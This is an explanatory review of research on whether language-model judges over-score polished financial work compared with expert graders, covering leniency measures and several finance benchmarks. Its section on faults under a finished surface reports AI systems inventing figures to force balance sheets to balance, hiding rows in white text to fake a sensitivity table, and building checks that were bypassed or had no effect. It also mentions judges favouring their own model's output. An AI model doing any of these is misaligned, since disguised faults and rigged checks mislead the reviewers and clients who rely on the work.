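# Do language-model judges over-score polished financial writing?

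## What does it mean for a judge to be lenient toward polished financial writing?

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade another system's output. Developers use model judges on open-ended work because no program can check the answers and qualified human graders are slow. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report that experts needed over 2.5 hours on average to grade a single task in *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark of 25 financial modelling tasks.

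Financial writing here includes investment memos, research reports and valuation models. A judge may give credit for polish, meaning features of a text that can change without changing its claims, such as fluency, jargon, a confident tone and neat layout. The judge should grade substance, meaning whether the figures, reasoning, sources and conclusions are right and sufficient for the task. A judge is lenient when it scores work higher than qualified experts score the same work, and its leniency is the difference between the two scores.

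### How a model judge works

A judge's prompt sets out the task, the work to grade and the form of the verdict. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model acts as an expert evaluator, explains its reasoning, and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Researchers call this pointwise scoring. The single score combines accuracy and clarity, and the prompt doesn't specify how much strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

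In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025). According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematics, comparisons are central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scores are important when the absolute level of quality matters, as in grading or feedback to students. A developer can also give the judge a reference answer, which is a verified correct answer to compare with the work. This helps most on factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

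Many developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry weights. Krumdick and colleagues ran their judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without one. Without a rubric, the judge gives a single score from 0 to 100, using a prompt written by someone with no financial expertise. On this scale, 100 means "client-ready", 60 to 79 means acceptable with notable gaps, and under 20 means total failure. The prompt lists data accuracy, completeness, formula integrity, and formatting and presentation as things to consider. A finance professional wrote the rubrics, which have as many as 140 criteria. Each rubric starts with a check that fails a submission outright for a basic fault, such as figures from the wrong fiscal period. It then awards points in graded steps. For example, the rubric for buyout models gives 50 points if every source is permitted and properly labelled,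 20 if one label is imprecise, and 10 if several are ambiguous.

Averaging such scores over many tasks gives a ranking of competing systems. Developers also use the scores in training. One baseline in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a linear mapping to turn the judge's rating directly into the reward. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) links the growing interest in rubrics to training in fields where verification is difficult.

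### Why finance makes the problem acute

Analysts write in a shared professional style, much of it explicit convention. One of the tasks from Krumdick and colleagues, a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts, prescribes blue font for typed-in numbers, black for formulas and navy headers with white bold text. The accompanying memo must include an executive summary, an investment thesis, deal terms, risks and mitigants. A bad analyst can follow these conventions too, and so can an AI system. The AI systems in that study often put fixed numbers where formulas belonged, so a workbook looked complete but nobody could update it. In several cases they inserted implausible, made-up values to make a balance sheet balance.

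A single wrong input can also spoil the result. Krumdick and colleagues note that an error of one percentage point in the discount rate can shift a valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars. Human analysts make mistakes too. In *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts’ DCF models*, Green, Hand and Zhang examined 120 discounted cash flow (DCF) models from reports that US brokers issued in 2012 and 2013. These models value a business by forecasting its cash flows and converting them to present value. The study estimated a median of three errors of theory or execution per model, plus four questionable economic judgments. Correcting a major error changed the mean valuation by between −2% and 14%. These were professional reports for investors, so a report can evidently look respectable and still contain faulty calculations.

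Much financial work has no single right answer either. Drawing on their experience validating AI applications in financial institutions, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that an output may be correct but incomplete, or fluent but poorly grounded in evidence, and that one reference answer is rarely enough to evaluate it. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a separate benchmark that shares a name with the one above, acknowledges that two analysts might give different but equally valid answers, and that the one that happens to overlap with the rubric may score higher. It argues that such accidents average out over many unrelated queries. That seems right for accidents of framing, but averaging would not remove a judge's bias toward polish, which pushes scores in the same direction on every query.

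### One memo in four versions

Take a short memo that values a business. It forecasts free cash flow (the cash left after costs, taxes and investment) of $100m next year, growing at 3% a year for ever. The discount rate, the yearly return that investors require for the risk, is 9%. The value today is the sum of all the future cash flows, each discounted back to the present:

100/1.09 + (100 × 1.03)/1.09² + (100 × 1.03²)/1.09³ + … = 100/(0.09 − 0.03) = 100/0.06 ≈ $1,667m

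Analysts call this figure a terminal value. It usually covers the years after a detailed forecast ends, but this memo has no detailed forecast, so the terminal value is the whole valuation.

A faulty version of the memo states the same cash flow, discount rate and growth rate but divides by 0.05 and reports $2,000m, which is $333m, or 20%, too high. The divisor is a small difference between two rates, so an error of one percentage point changes the result substantially. A reader who subtracts the 3% growth rate from the 9% discount rate can catch the error.

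Each version of the memo can be written in two styles. The plain text gives the inputs, the calculation and the recommendation in a few short sentences. The polished text adds headings, an executive summary, a confident tone and phrases such as "normalised cash flow profile" and "disciplined perpetuity growth assumption", but no new claims. This produces four memos: sound and plain, sound and polished, faulty and plain, and faulty and polished. A judge that graded only substance would give both sound memos the same mark and both faulty memos the same lower mark.

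A memo for an investment committee deserves some credit for being easy to read, since presentation is part of the job. The definition of leniency allows for this by using the experts' own scores as the baseline. If experts give five points for good presentation, the judge is lenient only if it gives more than five.

### Uniform and polish-dependent leniency

Suppose experts give the sound, plain memo 70 out of 100 and the faulty, polished memo 50. Two lenient judges grade the same memos. One adds 15 points to everything, while the other adds 5 points to plain work and 30 to polished work.

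| Memo | Experts | Judge with uniform leniency | Judge with polish-dependent leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Faulty, polished | 50 | 65 | 80 |

Both judges are too generous, but only the one that rewards polish picks the wrong memo. A judge's score can be written as *q* + *a* + *b·p*, where *q* is the experts' score, *a* is the excess that all work receives, *b* is the further excess for polish, and *p* is 1 for a polished text and 0 for a plain one. Because *a* is added to both memos' scores, it doesn't affect which one scores higher. The polished, faulty memo wins when *b* is larger than the gap in *q*. Here the gap is 20 points, and the second judge's *b* is 25.

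Uniform leniency still does harm wherever there is a cut-off. If the pass mark is 60, experts reject the faulty memo but the first judge accepts it at 65. Leniency also cannot stay uniform near the top of a bounded scale. If a judge adds 15 points to memos worth 88 and 95, both reach the maximum of 100. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar effect in practice, where scores cluster near the top of a 1–10 scale and often tie.

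Polish-dependent leniency, *b*, distorts a ranking when the competing memos differ in polish. If they are all equally polished, *b* raises their scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. But if one system writes tersely and another writes in the polished style of a bank, *b* favors the second. Switching to pairwise comparison removes *a*, because the judge no longer gives an absolute score, but it doesn't reduce *b*.

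A judge is lenient if it scores work higher than experts do on average, so a judge can be inaccurate without being lenient. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) reports both the signed gap from expert scores and the size of the gap regardless of sign. Four of its five judges were lenient, but one of these, Grok 4.3, was mostly erratic, with scores so far above and below the experts' that the errors nearly cancelled. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was the most reliable and scored about 1% below the experts. Other judges are clearly harsh. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), models tended to score student essays lower than human raters did, in the worst cases by more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Leniency therefore has to be measured for each judge and each kind of work, and results from other fields may not hold for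 finance.

### Self-preference is a different fault

A judge shows self-preference when it scores output from its own model or model family higher than the quality warrants. Unlike polish-dependent leniency, this bias depends on which model wrote the text rather than on how polished the prose is. A judge with self-preference but no leniency toward polish would over-score a faulty memo from another model in its family even in the memo's plain version.

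A judge can be lenient without favoring its own output. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) had five models assess merchant risk for the payments industry and compared their scores with those of 26 industry experts. The judges averaged 0.46 points above the experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own output 0.31 points lower than the other models did, the reverse of self-preference, but still scored 0.20 points above the experts.

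A judge can favour models from its own family without preferring a familiar style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that work from their own answers instead of an answer key. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, and models from one provider tend to make the same mistakes. A judge that would itself have divided by 0.05 will pass the faulty memo however it is written. An outside baseline is therefore valuable, and *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores to estimate how much a judge favours itself and its family.

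### Measuring agreement with experts

Four measures recur in this literature.

- Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.
- Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders give the same label beyond what chance would produce: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share to expect if each grader gave out labels at random in their usual proportions.
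- Macro-F1 takes, for each label, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the judge's uses of the label are right) and recall (how many true cases the judge finds), then averages over the labels so that a rare one counts as much as a common one.
- The false-pass rate is the share of faulty work that a judge marks as acceptable.

Suppose experts accept 80 memos out of 100 and a judge accepts all 100. The judge and the experts agree on 80% of the memos, but kappa is 0, macro-F1 is 0.44 and the false-pass rate is 100%. Real judges can come fairly close to this. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of feedback on high-school programming, judges recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones, a false-pass rate above 75%.

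Correlation with expert scores can hide a judge's leniency, because adding a constant to all the judge's scores leaves it unchanged. If experts score five memos at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 and a judge scores them at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the correlation is 1, even though every judge score is 20 points too high. At a pass mark of 60, the experts fail two memos and the judge fails none. A judge that compressed its scores for the same memos to 85, 87.5, 90, 92.5 and 95 would also have a correlation of 1.

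Even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show whether a judge's score of 85 means what a bank's own analysts would mean by 85. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports absolute error and pass-or-fail agreement alongside correlation. The choice of measure changes which judges look good. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human graders, but only 27 stayed in the top tier once agreement was also measured with kappa. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people and judges often agreed on the order but gave different absolute scores, which is close to uniform leniency or uniform strictness. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, collected correlations from 13 studies, with a median of 0.69, and advises reading them separately from agreement.

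### The thirteen-judge study of 2024

Reports that language-model judges are generally biased toward leniency go back at least to *Judging the Judges*, by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024). They tested thirteen judges (eleven language models and two simple word-matching rules) on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The language models saw the reference answers and replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Human graders agreed with one another almost perfectly on this task, so a judge's disagreement with them was very unlikely to be a matter of opinion.

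One study estimated leniency by assuming that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c and, in the remaining cases, says "correct" with probability *P*₊. A *P*₊ above 0.5 means that the judge leans toward approval in those remaining cases. The estimates were 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging. Leniency in this sense is narrower than scoring answers higher than experts do. If a share *t* of the answers is truly correct, the judge's net excess is (1 − *P*c)(*P*₊ − *t*), which is largest when the system being judged is weak and can be negative when it is strong. GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine models slightly below the human graders.

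Mistral 7B, a small model, scored the nine about 10 points too high on average, with gaps from under 5 to over 18 points. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. Thakur and colleagues also replaced Cohen's kappa with Scott's pi, a closely related measure. Kappa corrects for chance agreement by taking each grader's own pass rate as given, but a difference in pass rates is part of what one wants to detect. For the judge that accepts all 100 memos, kappa is 0 and pi is −0.11.

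These judges are several generations old, and the answers they graded were only a few words long, which left little room for polish. They had more trouble catching vague answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of what the question asked for.

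## Do model judges give financial work higher marks than experts do?

Model judges give spreadsheets built by AI systems much higher marks than experts do. The main evidence comes from *FrontierFinance*, where a model judge scored AI work higher than human graders did, even with an expert's rubric to follow. In a study of exam essays, however, the human grader gave more points than the model judge. Neither result means much without knowing how the judge arrived at its marks and how closely experts agree on theirs.

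### Human and machine grades in FrontierFinance

The benchmark's 25 tasks cover five types of financial model, with five tasks each. A merger model calculates how earnings change when one company buys another. A three-statement model forecasts a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement together, so that a change in one carries through to the others. A buyout model tests whether a company can repay the debt that financed its purchase and still earn the buyers a return. A lender model tests whether a borrower can meet its debts. The fifth type is the DCF model. Only the buyout tasks require a memo as well as a spreadsheet.

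Because grading by hand is slow, Krumdick and colleagues had people grade only ten tasks, two of each type. Finance professionals with two to five years of experience also did these tasks and took 18.3 hours on average, while the AI systems took about an hour or less. The human graders gave the professionals' work 77.2% on average, GPT-5.4's work 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6's work 61.8%. They judged that it would be quicker to start again than to repair one of the professionals' ten financial models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

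The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had tools for searching company filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and for reading and analysing spreadsheets. It worked through the rubric category by category and scored the AI systems on all 25 tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 87.5% and Opus 4.6 averaged 83.0%, which are 17 and 21 points above their averages from human graders. But humans graded only 10 of the tasks, and the other 15 may have been easier. Krumdick and colleagues also compare the judge with humans on the same work and conclude that the judge consistently overestimated scores, but they only plot this comparison and don't list the scores.

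Averages for each type of model bring the two sets of grades closer together.

| Type of model | GPT-5.4: humans (2 tasks) | GPT-5.4: judge (5 tasks) | Opus 4.6: humans (2 tasks) | Opus 4.6: judge (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 75.3 | 92.0 | 74.3 | 89.4 |
| Three-statement | 61.5 | 76.9 | 52.1 | 76.2 |
| Buyout | 69.4 | 85.7 | 55.7 | 79.6 |
| Lender | 73.7 | 85.5 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| DCF | 74.6 | 97.4 | 59.9 | 91.7 |
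| All | 70.9 | 87.5 | 61.8 | 83.0 |

The judge's average is higher than the experts' in every row for both systems. For the DCF models, we can also calculate a minimum gap on the tasks that humans graded. The judge's five DCF scores for GPT-5.4 average 97.4, so they total 487. No score can exceed 100, so the three tasks without human grades contribute at most 300, and the other two must average at least 93.5. The human graders gave those two an average of 74.6. If the judge and the humans scored the same files, the judge's scores were therefore at least 18.9 points higher on average. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 19 points for Opus 4.6's DCF models and nearly 5 for GPT-5.4's merger models. For the remaining groups, the bound is too loose to show whether the judge scored the same tasks higher.

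Both the judge and the human graders put GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus 4.6 for every type of model, although the judge halved the overall gap, from 9.1 points to 4.5. The judge's inflated scores matter more when someone compares grades from different sources. A reader who compared the judge's 87.5% and 83.0% with the professionals' 77.2% would conclude that both AI systems outperform professionals, but the human graders, who scored all three, reached the opposite conclusion.

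### Faults under a finished surface

The human graders found that both systems were good at the early part of the job, such as extracting figures from filings and writing a coherent rationale, but had trouble building the financial models. Some formulas combined unrelated quantities or linked a projection to the wrong period. Neither system could keep circular calculations working, where interest depends on debt, debt depends on cash flow, and cash flow depends on interest.

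Some faults were hard to see. A buyout model normally includes a sensitivity table, which shows how the return changes with the purchase price and the later sale price. Spreadsheet programs have a built-in function for this, but one AI system imitated it with about 88 hidden rows that had missing labels and white text. A reader looking at the sheet would see a normal table.

The systems also forced balance sheets to balance, which is more serious. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its equity, and analysts use this identity to detect errors because a mistake elsewhere in the model usually breaks it. An invented figure that closes the gap hides the mistake without fixing it. According to Krumdick and colleagues, the systems sometimes included validation checks but then bypassed them or built them so that they had no effect.

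A judge can miss such faults even with a rubric that covers them. The buyout rubric gives 30 points for transparency if a workbook has no hidden fixed numbers, forced balancing figures or manual overrides. A judge that doesn't find the hidden rows will award the 30 points. Another criterion gives 20 points if the sources of money for the deal equal its uses and a visible check cell confirms it. The judge may look only at the check cell. Krumdick and colleagues don't break down the judge's over-scoring by criterion, so we can't tell how much of it came from hidden faults and how much from lenient marking of faults the judge noticed.

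The judge was lenient toward work that looks finished, but this is weak evidence about how it scores prose. It couldn't operate a desktop, so it read the workbooks through a tool and probably never saw them laid out on a screen. It could see that the requested sections, labels and checks were there. The memo accounts for 180 of the buyout rubric's 940 points, and the spreadsheet's format and the memo's presentation together account for only 25. If fluent writing had driven the inflation, one would expect a larger excess on the buyout tasks, the only ones with a memo. The excess there was 16 points for GPT-5.4 and 24 for Opus 4.6, close to the averages for the spreadsheet-only tasks (17 and 21).

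### What the expert rubric changed

The correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades was only 0.204 without the rubric and rose to 0.627 with it. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line prediction from the judge's scores would account for about 4% of the variation in human grades without the rubric and 39% with it.

The improvement with the rubric is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the correlations were calculated from the 20 AI submissions that people graded (two systems, ten tasks each), the 95% confidence interval is about −0.26 to 0.59 without the rubric and 0.26 to 0.84 with it. These intervals overlap, but comparing the two correlations on the same submissions is more sensitive than the overlap suggests. The gain could also come from expertise as much as from the number of criteria, because only the rubric involved a finance professional.

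The rubric listed what to look for, which helped the judge separate better work from worse, but the judge's marks were still higher overall than the human graders'.

### An examiner more generous than the judge

Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, expected a model judge to give marks that were too high. They had 23 language models take mock papers for Level III of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the last of three exams for investment professionals. The essay part has 43 questions worth 149 points, based on 11 short case descriptions. An earlier study had reported that model judges often favor fluent style over correct substance, so the researchers also had a certified Level III grader mark all 989 answers, 43 from each model.

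The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its prompt contained the question, the case description, a reference answer, a grading rubric and the range of possible scores. It also included instructions to follow the criteria strictly, give no subjective partial credit and use only whole numbers. The human grader awarded 5.6 points more than the judge on average, so the judge was harsh by the definition of leniency used here.

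The two agreed exactly on about 70% of the 43 questions, so the difference came from the other 13 or so. The 5.6-point gap on the study's 100-point scale corresponds to about 8 of the paper's 149 points, a net difference of roughly two-thirds of a point per disputed question. A gap of about this size would arise if the human gave a mark for half-right answers and the judge followed its prompt, which forbids doing so. Shetty and colleagues didn't run the judge with a more permissive prompt, so this explanation is untested.

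The study's summary that humans grade essays more leniently than language models do goes further than its data. The study compared one model judge, given a deliberately strict prompt, with one human grader on answers that language models wrote. It shows that a model judge can grade financial writing more harshly than a qualified person does, so these judges are not always lenient.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

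A likely reason is how each judge arrives at a mark. In the spreadsheet study, a workbook with every requested section seems to deserve most of its points until the judge finds something wrong. In the exam, an answer earns points when the judge finds something in it that matches the reference answer or rubric. A judge that overlooks things will therefore give too many points in the spreadsheet study and too few in the exam.

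A judge that overlooks 30% of what it should notice will score too high if it deducts points for faults, and too low if it awards points for good material. Suppose a workbook has faults that should lose it 40 points out of 100, so it deserves 60. The judge finds only 28 points' worth of faults and gives it 72, which is 12 too many. If an essay contains material worth 60 points, the same judge recognises only 42 points' worth, so its score is 18 too low.

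When work loses points for faults, a judge that fails to make a share *m* of the experts' deductions will exceed their score, *q*, by *m*(100 − *q*). For a given *m*, the excess is larger for worse work. The averages in *FrontierFinance* fit this pattern well. Human graders deducted 29.1 points from GPT-5.4's work and 38.2 from Opus 4.6's, while the judge deducted 12.5 and 17.0, so *m* is 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because the sets of tasks differed, but they suggest that Opus 4.6's excess could be larger because the graders found more fault with its work. Favouritism is also possible, since Anthropic makes both Opus 4.6 and the judge, and *FrontierFinance* excluded Sonnet 4.6 from one analysis because it showed signs of over-scoring its own work.

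Under the formula, polish could also change the ranking even if the judge gives no credit for style. If *m* is the same for all work, the judge's scores are closer together than the true scores but in the same order. If polish makes faults harder to find, *m* is higher for polished work and the order can change. For example, a plain workbook worth 70 with an *m* of 0.3 gets 79 from the judge, while a polished one worth 60 with an *m* of 0.6 gets 84.

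The choice of judge model might also matter, since GPT-4.1 is much older than Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6's scores were much closer to those of human graders in another finance study, *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026). *FinTrace* tested 13 language models on 800 financial questions that require calls to data tools, for example to fetch a balance sheet or a price history. Sonnet 4.6 rated the quality of each final answer from 1 to 5, given a reference answer and an example of a good way to reach it. Pairs of human annotators, who didn't know which model they were grading, scored ten of these answers from each of three models.

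| System | Two annotators' averages (10 answers) | Judge's average (800 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.20 and 2.40 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.90 and 2.10 | 2.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.90 and 1.70 | 2.10 |

The judge scored above the midpoint of the two annotators each time, by 0.1 to 0.3 points, or 2% to 8% of the scale's range. The gaps in the spreadsheet study were 17% and 21%. The comparison again mixes a small sample with a full set, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the same judge model seems far less lenient when it can compare a short answer with a correct one than when it has to audit a large workbook. This suggests that the task and the materials influence leniency more than the model does.

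Model judges aren't always harsh when they grade short answers against a reference, either. Most of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested on trivia tended to mark doubtful answers correct. Results within finance are also mixed, as model judges of merchant risk in the payments industry gave somewhat higher scores than the industry's experts. How a judge handles a doubtful case depends partly on its instructions, and the judge in the CFA study was instructed to withhold the point.

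### Judges that agree on the ranking but not on the mark

Whether a model judge gives higher marks than experts also depends on the judge. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 4,800 tasks from the work of Chinese research analysts. In the part closest to an investment report, a model answers an open question about an event and its consequences. Two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, score the answer on 12 indicators, including factual density, the completeness of the causal chain and the logical hierarchy of the text.

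The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.94, but one judge was systematically stricter than the other. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank and diagnose models, and warn against reading them as calibrated measures of quality. They weighted the two judges' scores so that the combined score best matched experts' annotations. If the weights add up to one, the combined score lies between the two judges' scores. It can then balance a lenient judge against a harsh one, but it will still be too high when both are too generous.

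One model judge can be stricter than another on some criteria and more generous on others. When Cao and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and kept all prompts and answers the same, the ranking of the 13 models barely changed (rank correlation 0.989). But the average score for factual correctness fell from 2.11 to 1.81 on the five-point scale, while the average for whether each step made progress toward the answer rose from 2.58 to 3.05. Subtracting a fixed number of points from a judge's total would not correct both differences.

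Some scores in *FinReasoning* suggest that its judge may reward fluency. DianJin-R1-7B, a small model trained for finance, scored 30.9 on the tasks that check retrieval and calculation against a database without a judge, but 70.8 on the judged analysis. Llama-3.1-70B scored 70.3 on the database tasks and 37.7 on the analysis. The researchers attribute Llama's low score partly to its limited Chinese, and they say current financial training teaches models to imitate financial language more than to handle data systematically. These scores could come from a judge that over-rewards financial language, or from an accurate judge, since writing an analysis and querying a database are different skills and a model may be good at only one. Deciding between these explanations would require expert scores for the same analyses.

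Zhu and colleagues had two financial experts check a sample of the judges' verdicts and told them to reject any that were too lenient or too harsh merely because of fluency, length or superficial formatting. The sample was 10% according to the main text but 20%, or 11,400 cases, according to an appendix. The experts agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.79 on error correction and 0.76 on the open analyses. This doesn't show that the judges were right, because the experts could agree that a verdict was wrong. The experts also saw the judge's score before giving their opinion, which may have drawn them toward it. Having experts score the answers without seeing the judge's verdict is a better test of leniency.

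### How reliable are the experts' own grades?

All these comparisons treat the human grade as correct, but the people who graded the AI work in *FrontierFinance* were somewhat less expert than the word "expert" suggests. They were trained annotators of financial data with finance degrees and two to three years of experience, mostly in building templates rather than whole financial models. A finance analyst guided them and verified their scorecards. A finance expert graded the financial models built by professionals, so the difference in scores between human and AI work may partly reflect who graded each.

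Two or three annotators graded each AI submission. Their scores had a correlation of 0.986 with one another and 0.965 with the lead expert's. The rubric's precise tiers probably help explain these very high correlations. But people's scores can also correlate highly when one grader is consistently harsher than another. The annotators had the analyst's guidance too, so their agreement with expert opinion wasn't entirely independent. When they and the expert disagreed, it was usually about whether a financial model was built so that others could verify and maintain it, and rarely about whether a number was correct.

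People agree much less when they have to give one overall mark. The annotators in *FinTrace* reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.567 on final answers, where, as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance. They had to combine accuracy, completeness, clarity and presentation into one score, and they weighted these differently. In two of the three pairs of annotators, one person's average was 0.8 points above the other's. That is 20% of the range on a scale from 1 to 5, about as large as the judge's excess over human graders in the spreadsheet study. When a judge is compared with only one grader, that person's severity can therefore look like a fault in the judge. This is a particular concern for the CFA result, where the gap is 5.6 points and one person marked all the answers.

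Breaking the grade into yes-or-no questions only partly solves the problem. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,040 reports that ten AI research products wrote in answer to real users' questions about stocks, sectors and precious metals. They compared three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, with three model judges on 4,052 decisions about whether a report met a given criterion. The analysts' average pairwise kappa was 0.622, and one of them disagreed with the other two on nearly a quarter of the decisions.

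Luan and colleagues report that the models agreed with the experts on 84.8% of decisions, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81.1%). Their other figures cast some doubt on this gap. The three experts were unanimous on 3,112 of the 4,052 decisions, or 76.8%. When three people answer yes or no and aren't unanimous, exactly one of the three possible pairs agrees. So if every expert answered every question, the average agreement between two experts should be 76.8% plus a third of the remaining 23.2%, or 84.5%, which is almost the same as the models' 84.8%.

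*FinTrace* has a similar result, with a judge–human agreement of 0.720 on final answers against 0.567 between humans. Part of this gap arises because the researchers compared the judge with the mean of two annotators, which cancels out some of the difference in severity between them. If one annotator always gives 2 where the other gives 4, they never agree, but a judge that gives 3 agrees perfectly with their mean. The two figures also come from different formulas, alpha for the humans and a weighted kappa for the judge, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning. They do support Cao and colleagues' more modest claim that the judge tends to fall between the human raters.

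*FinResearchBench II* reports 98.67% agreement between models and experts, but only on the 2,867 decisions where all three experts agreed with each other and all three models did too. This excludes the 29% of decisions where either group was split, which is where leniency could matter most. Across all decisions, the majority of the models matched the majority of the experts 90.4% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the models were more lenient than the experts, because a judge that gives too many yeses can have the same agreement rate as one that gives too many noes.

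The later stages of that benchmark offer one hint that model judges may be too generous. The researchers kept only criteria on which the three models agreed for all ten reports, then removed the 1,087 that gave every report the same result. Of these, 1,056 were always "yes" and 31 always "no". Luan and colleagues conclude that language models, which also wrote the criteria, tend to write ones that most reports can satisfy. That is plausible, since the models derived the criteria from the reports themselves, but judges that approve too readily would produce the same pattern.

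Experts agree more when they compare pieces of work than when they score them. In *FinTrace*, all six annotators' average scores put the three systems in the same order, even though some annotators marked more harshly than others. In a separate exercise, four finance experts chose the best of three attempts at each of 100 questions, and their choices matched a model judge's with a kappa of 0.89. Experts' rankings of systems are therefore a fairly reliable check on a judge, more so than the exact level of their marks. Because a claim that a judge is lenient depends on the level of the marks, it needs either a large gap or several independent graders to support it. The spreadsheet study has both, although its graders shared a supervisor.

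### Are human readers swayed by polish too?

Experts may also over-reward polish, in which case comparing a judge's marks with theirs understates the judge's leniency. Suppose that good presentation deserves 5 points, experts give it 12 and a judge gives it 20. The judge looks 8 points too generous compared with the experts, but its real excess is 15, because the experts are themselves 7 points too generous.

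Polished writing may explain why human graders gave higher marks than the model judge in the CFA study. Language models wrote all the answers, and fluent text is what they produce most easily. The human graders may have given well-written but incomplete answers the benefit of the doubt, while the judge had to match answers strictly against the criteria. But the human graders may also have correctly recognised partial understanding. To separate these explanations, the same grader would have to mark plain and polished versions of the same answers, and Shetty and colleagues graded each answer only as the model wrote it.

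The spreadsheet study offers some evidence on the other side. Its human graders objected to hidden rows and forced balances in a workbook that looked complete. But they also cared about presentation, marking the AI work down for departing from the usual structure and format and praising the professionals' models for being well organised and easy to check. The professionals got the highest average score, even though the graders found their forecasts sometimes simplistic, with flat growth rates or fixed percentages of sales and little justification.

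That isn't necessarily a bias toward polish, because an orderly workbook helps a colleague find mistakes, so some of what looks like presentation is part of the substance. The buyout rubric reflects this professional view. It gives 30 points for a transparent structure, 15 for the quality of the revenue forecast, and 15 for the quality of the margin and expense forecast. But a grader who follows such a rubric faithfully can give a high mark to a tidy workbook with weak forecasts, and so could a judge that reproduced the experts' scores exactly.

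## Can a judge detect a well-written answer that is wrong?

A model judge can usually detect a well-written wrong answer if it can answer the question itself or has a correct answer to compare with. Otherwise, its verdicts on financial questions match those of experts only slightly more often than chance. The studies that measured this drop in agreement didn't test whether good writing then decides the verdict.

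### Questions the judge could not answer itself

The main evidence from finance comes from Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 business and finance questions with a full worked answer to each, arranged in 80 two-part conversations. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify, and the analysts aimed for questions with only one right answer. The researchers call this set BFF-Bench, for Business and Finance Fundamentals. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older general test with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found and corrected 15 of those 40 reference answers that were wrong or had the right result but invalid reasoning.

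Six language models each answered all 200 questions, which produced 960 answers on finance and 240 on the MT-Bench questions. Three people then labelled each of the 1,200 answers "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They could see the reference answer, and they marked an answer incorrect if any intermediate step was wrong. They were warned in their guidelines that a model that doesn't know an answer will generally try to fool the grader with a confident wrong one. All three agreed on "correct" or "incorrect" for 54% of the answers. The researchers excluded the 14% without a clear consensus, which left 1,036 answers. They named the collection of labels VERDICTS.

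Five of the six models also served as judges, with a prompt that covered only correctness. Each judge graded the answers without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and humans, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer | Could not answer: human reference |
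|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 has a margin of error of 0.14, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Giving GPT-4o its own wrong answer as the reference didn't help, but a human reference raised kappa to 0.81. The reference also mattered more than the judge's size. Over all questions, the small Qwen model reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them.

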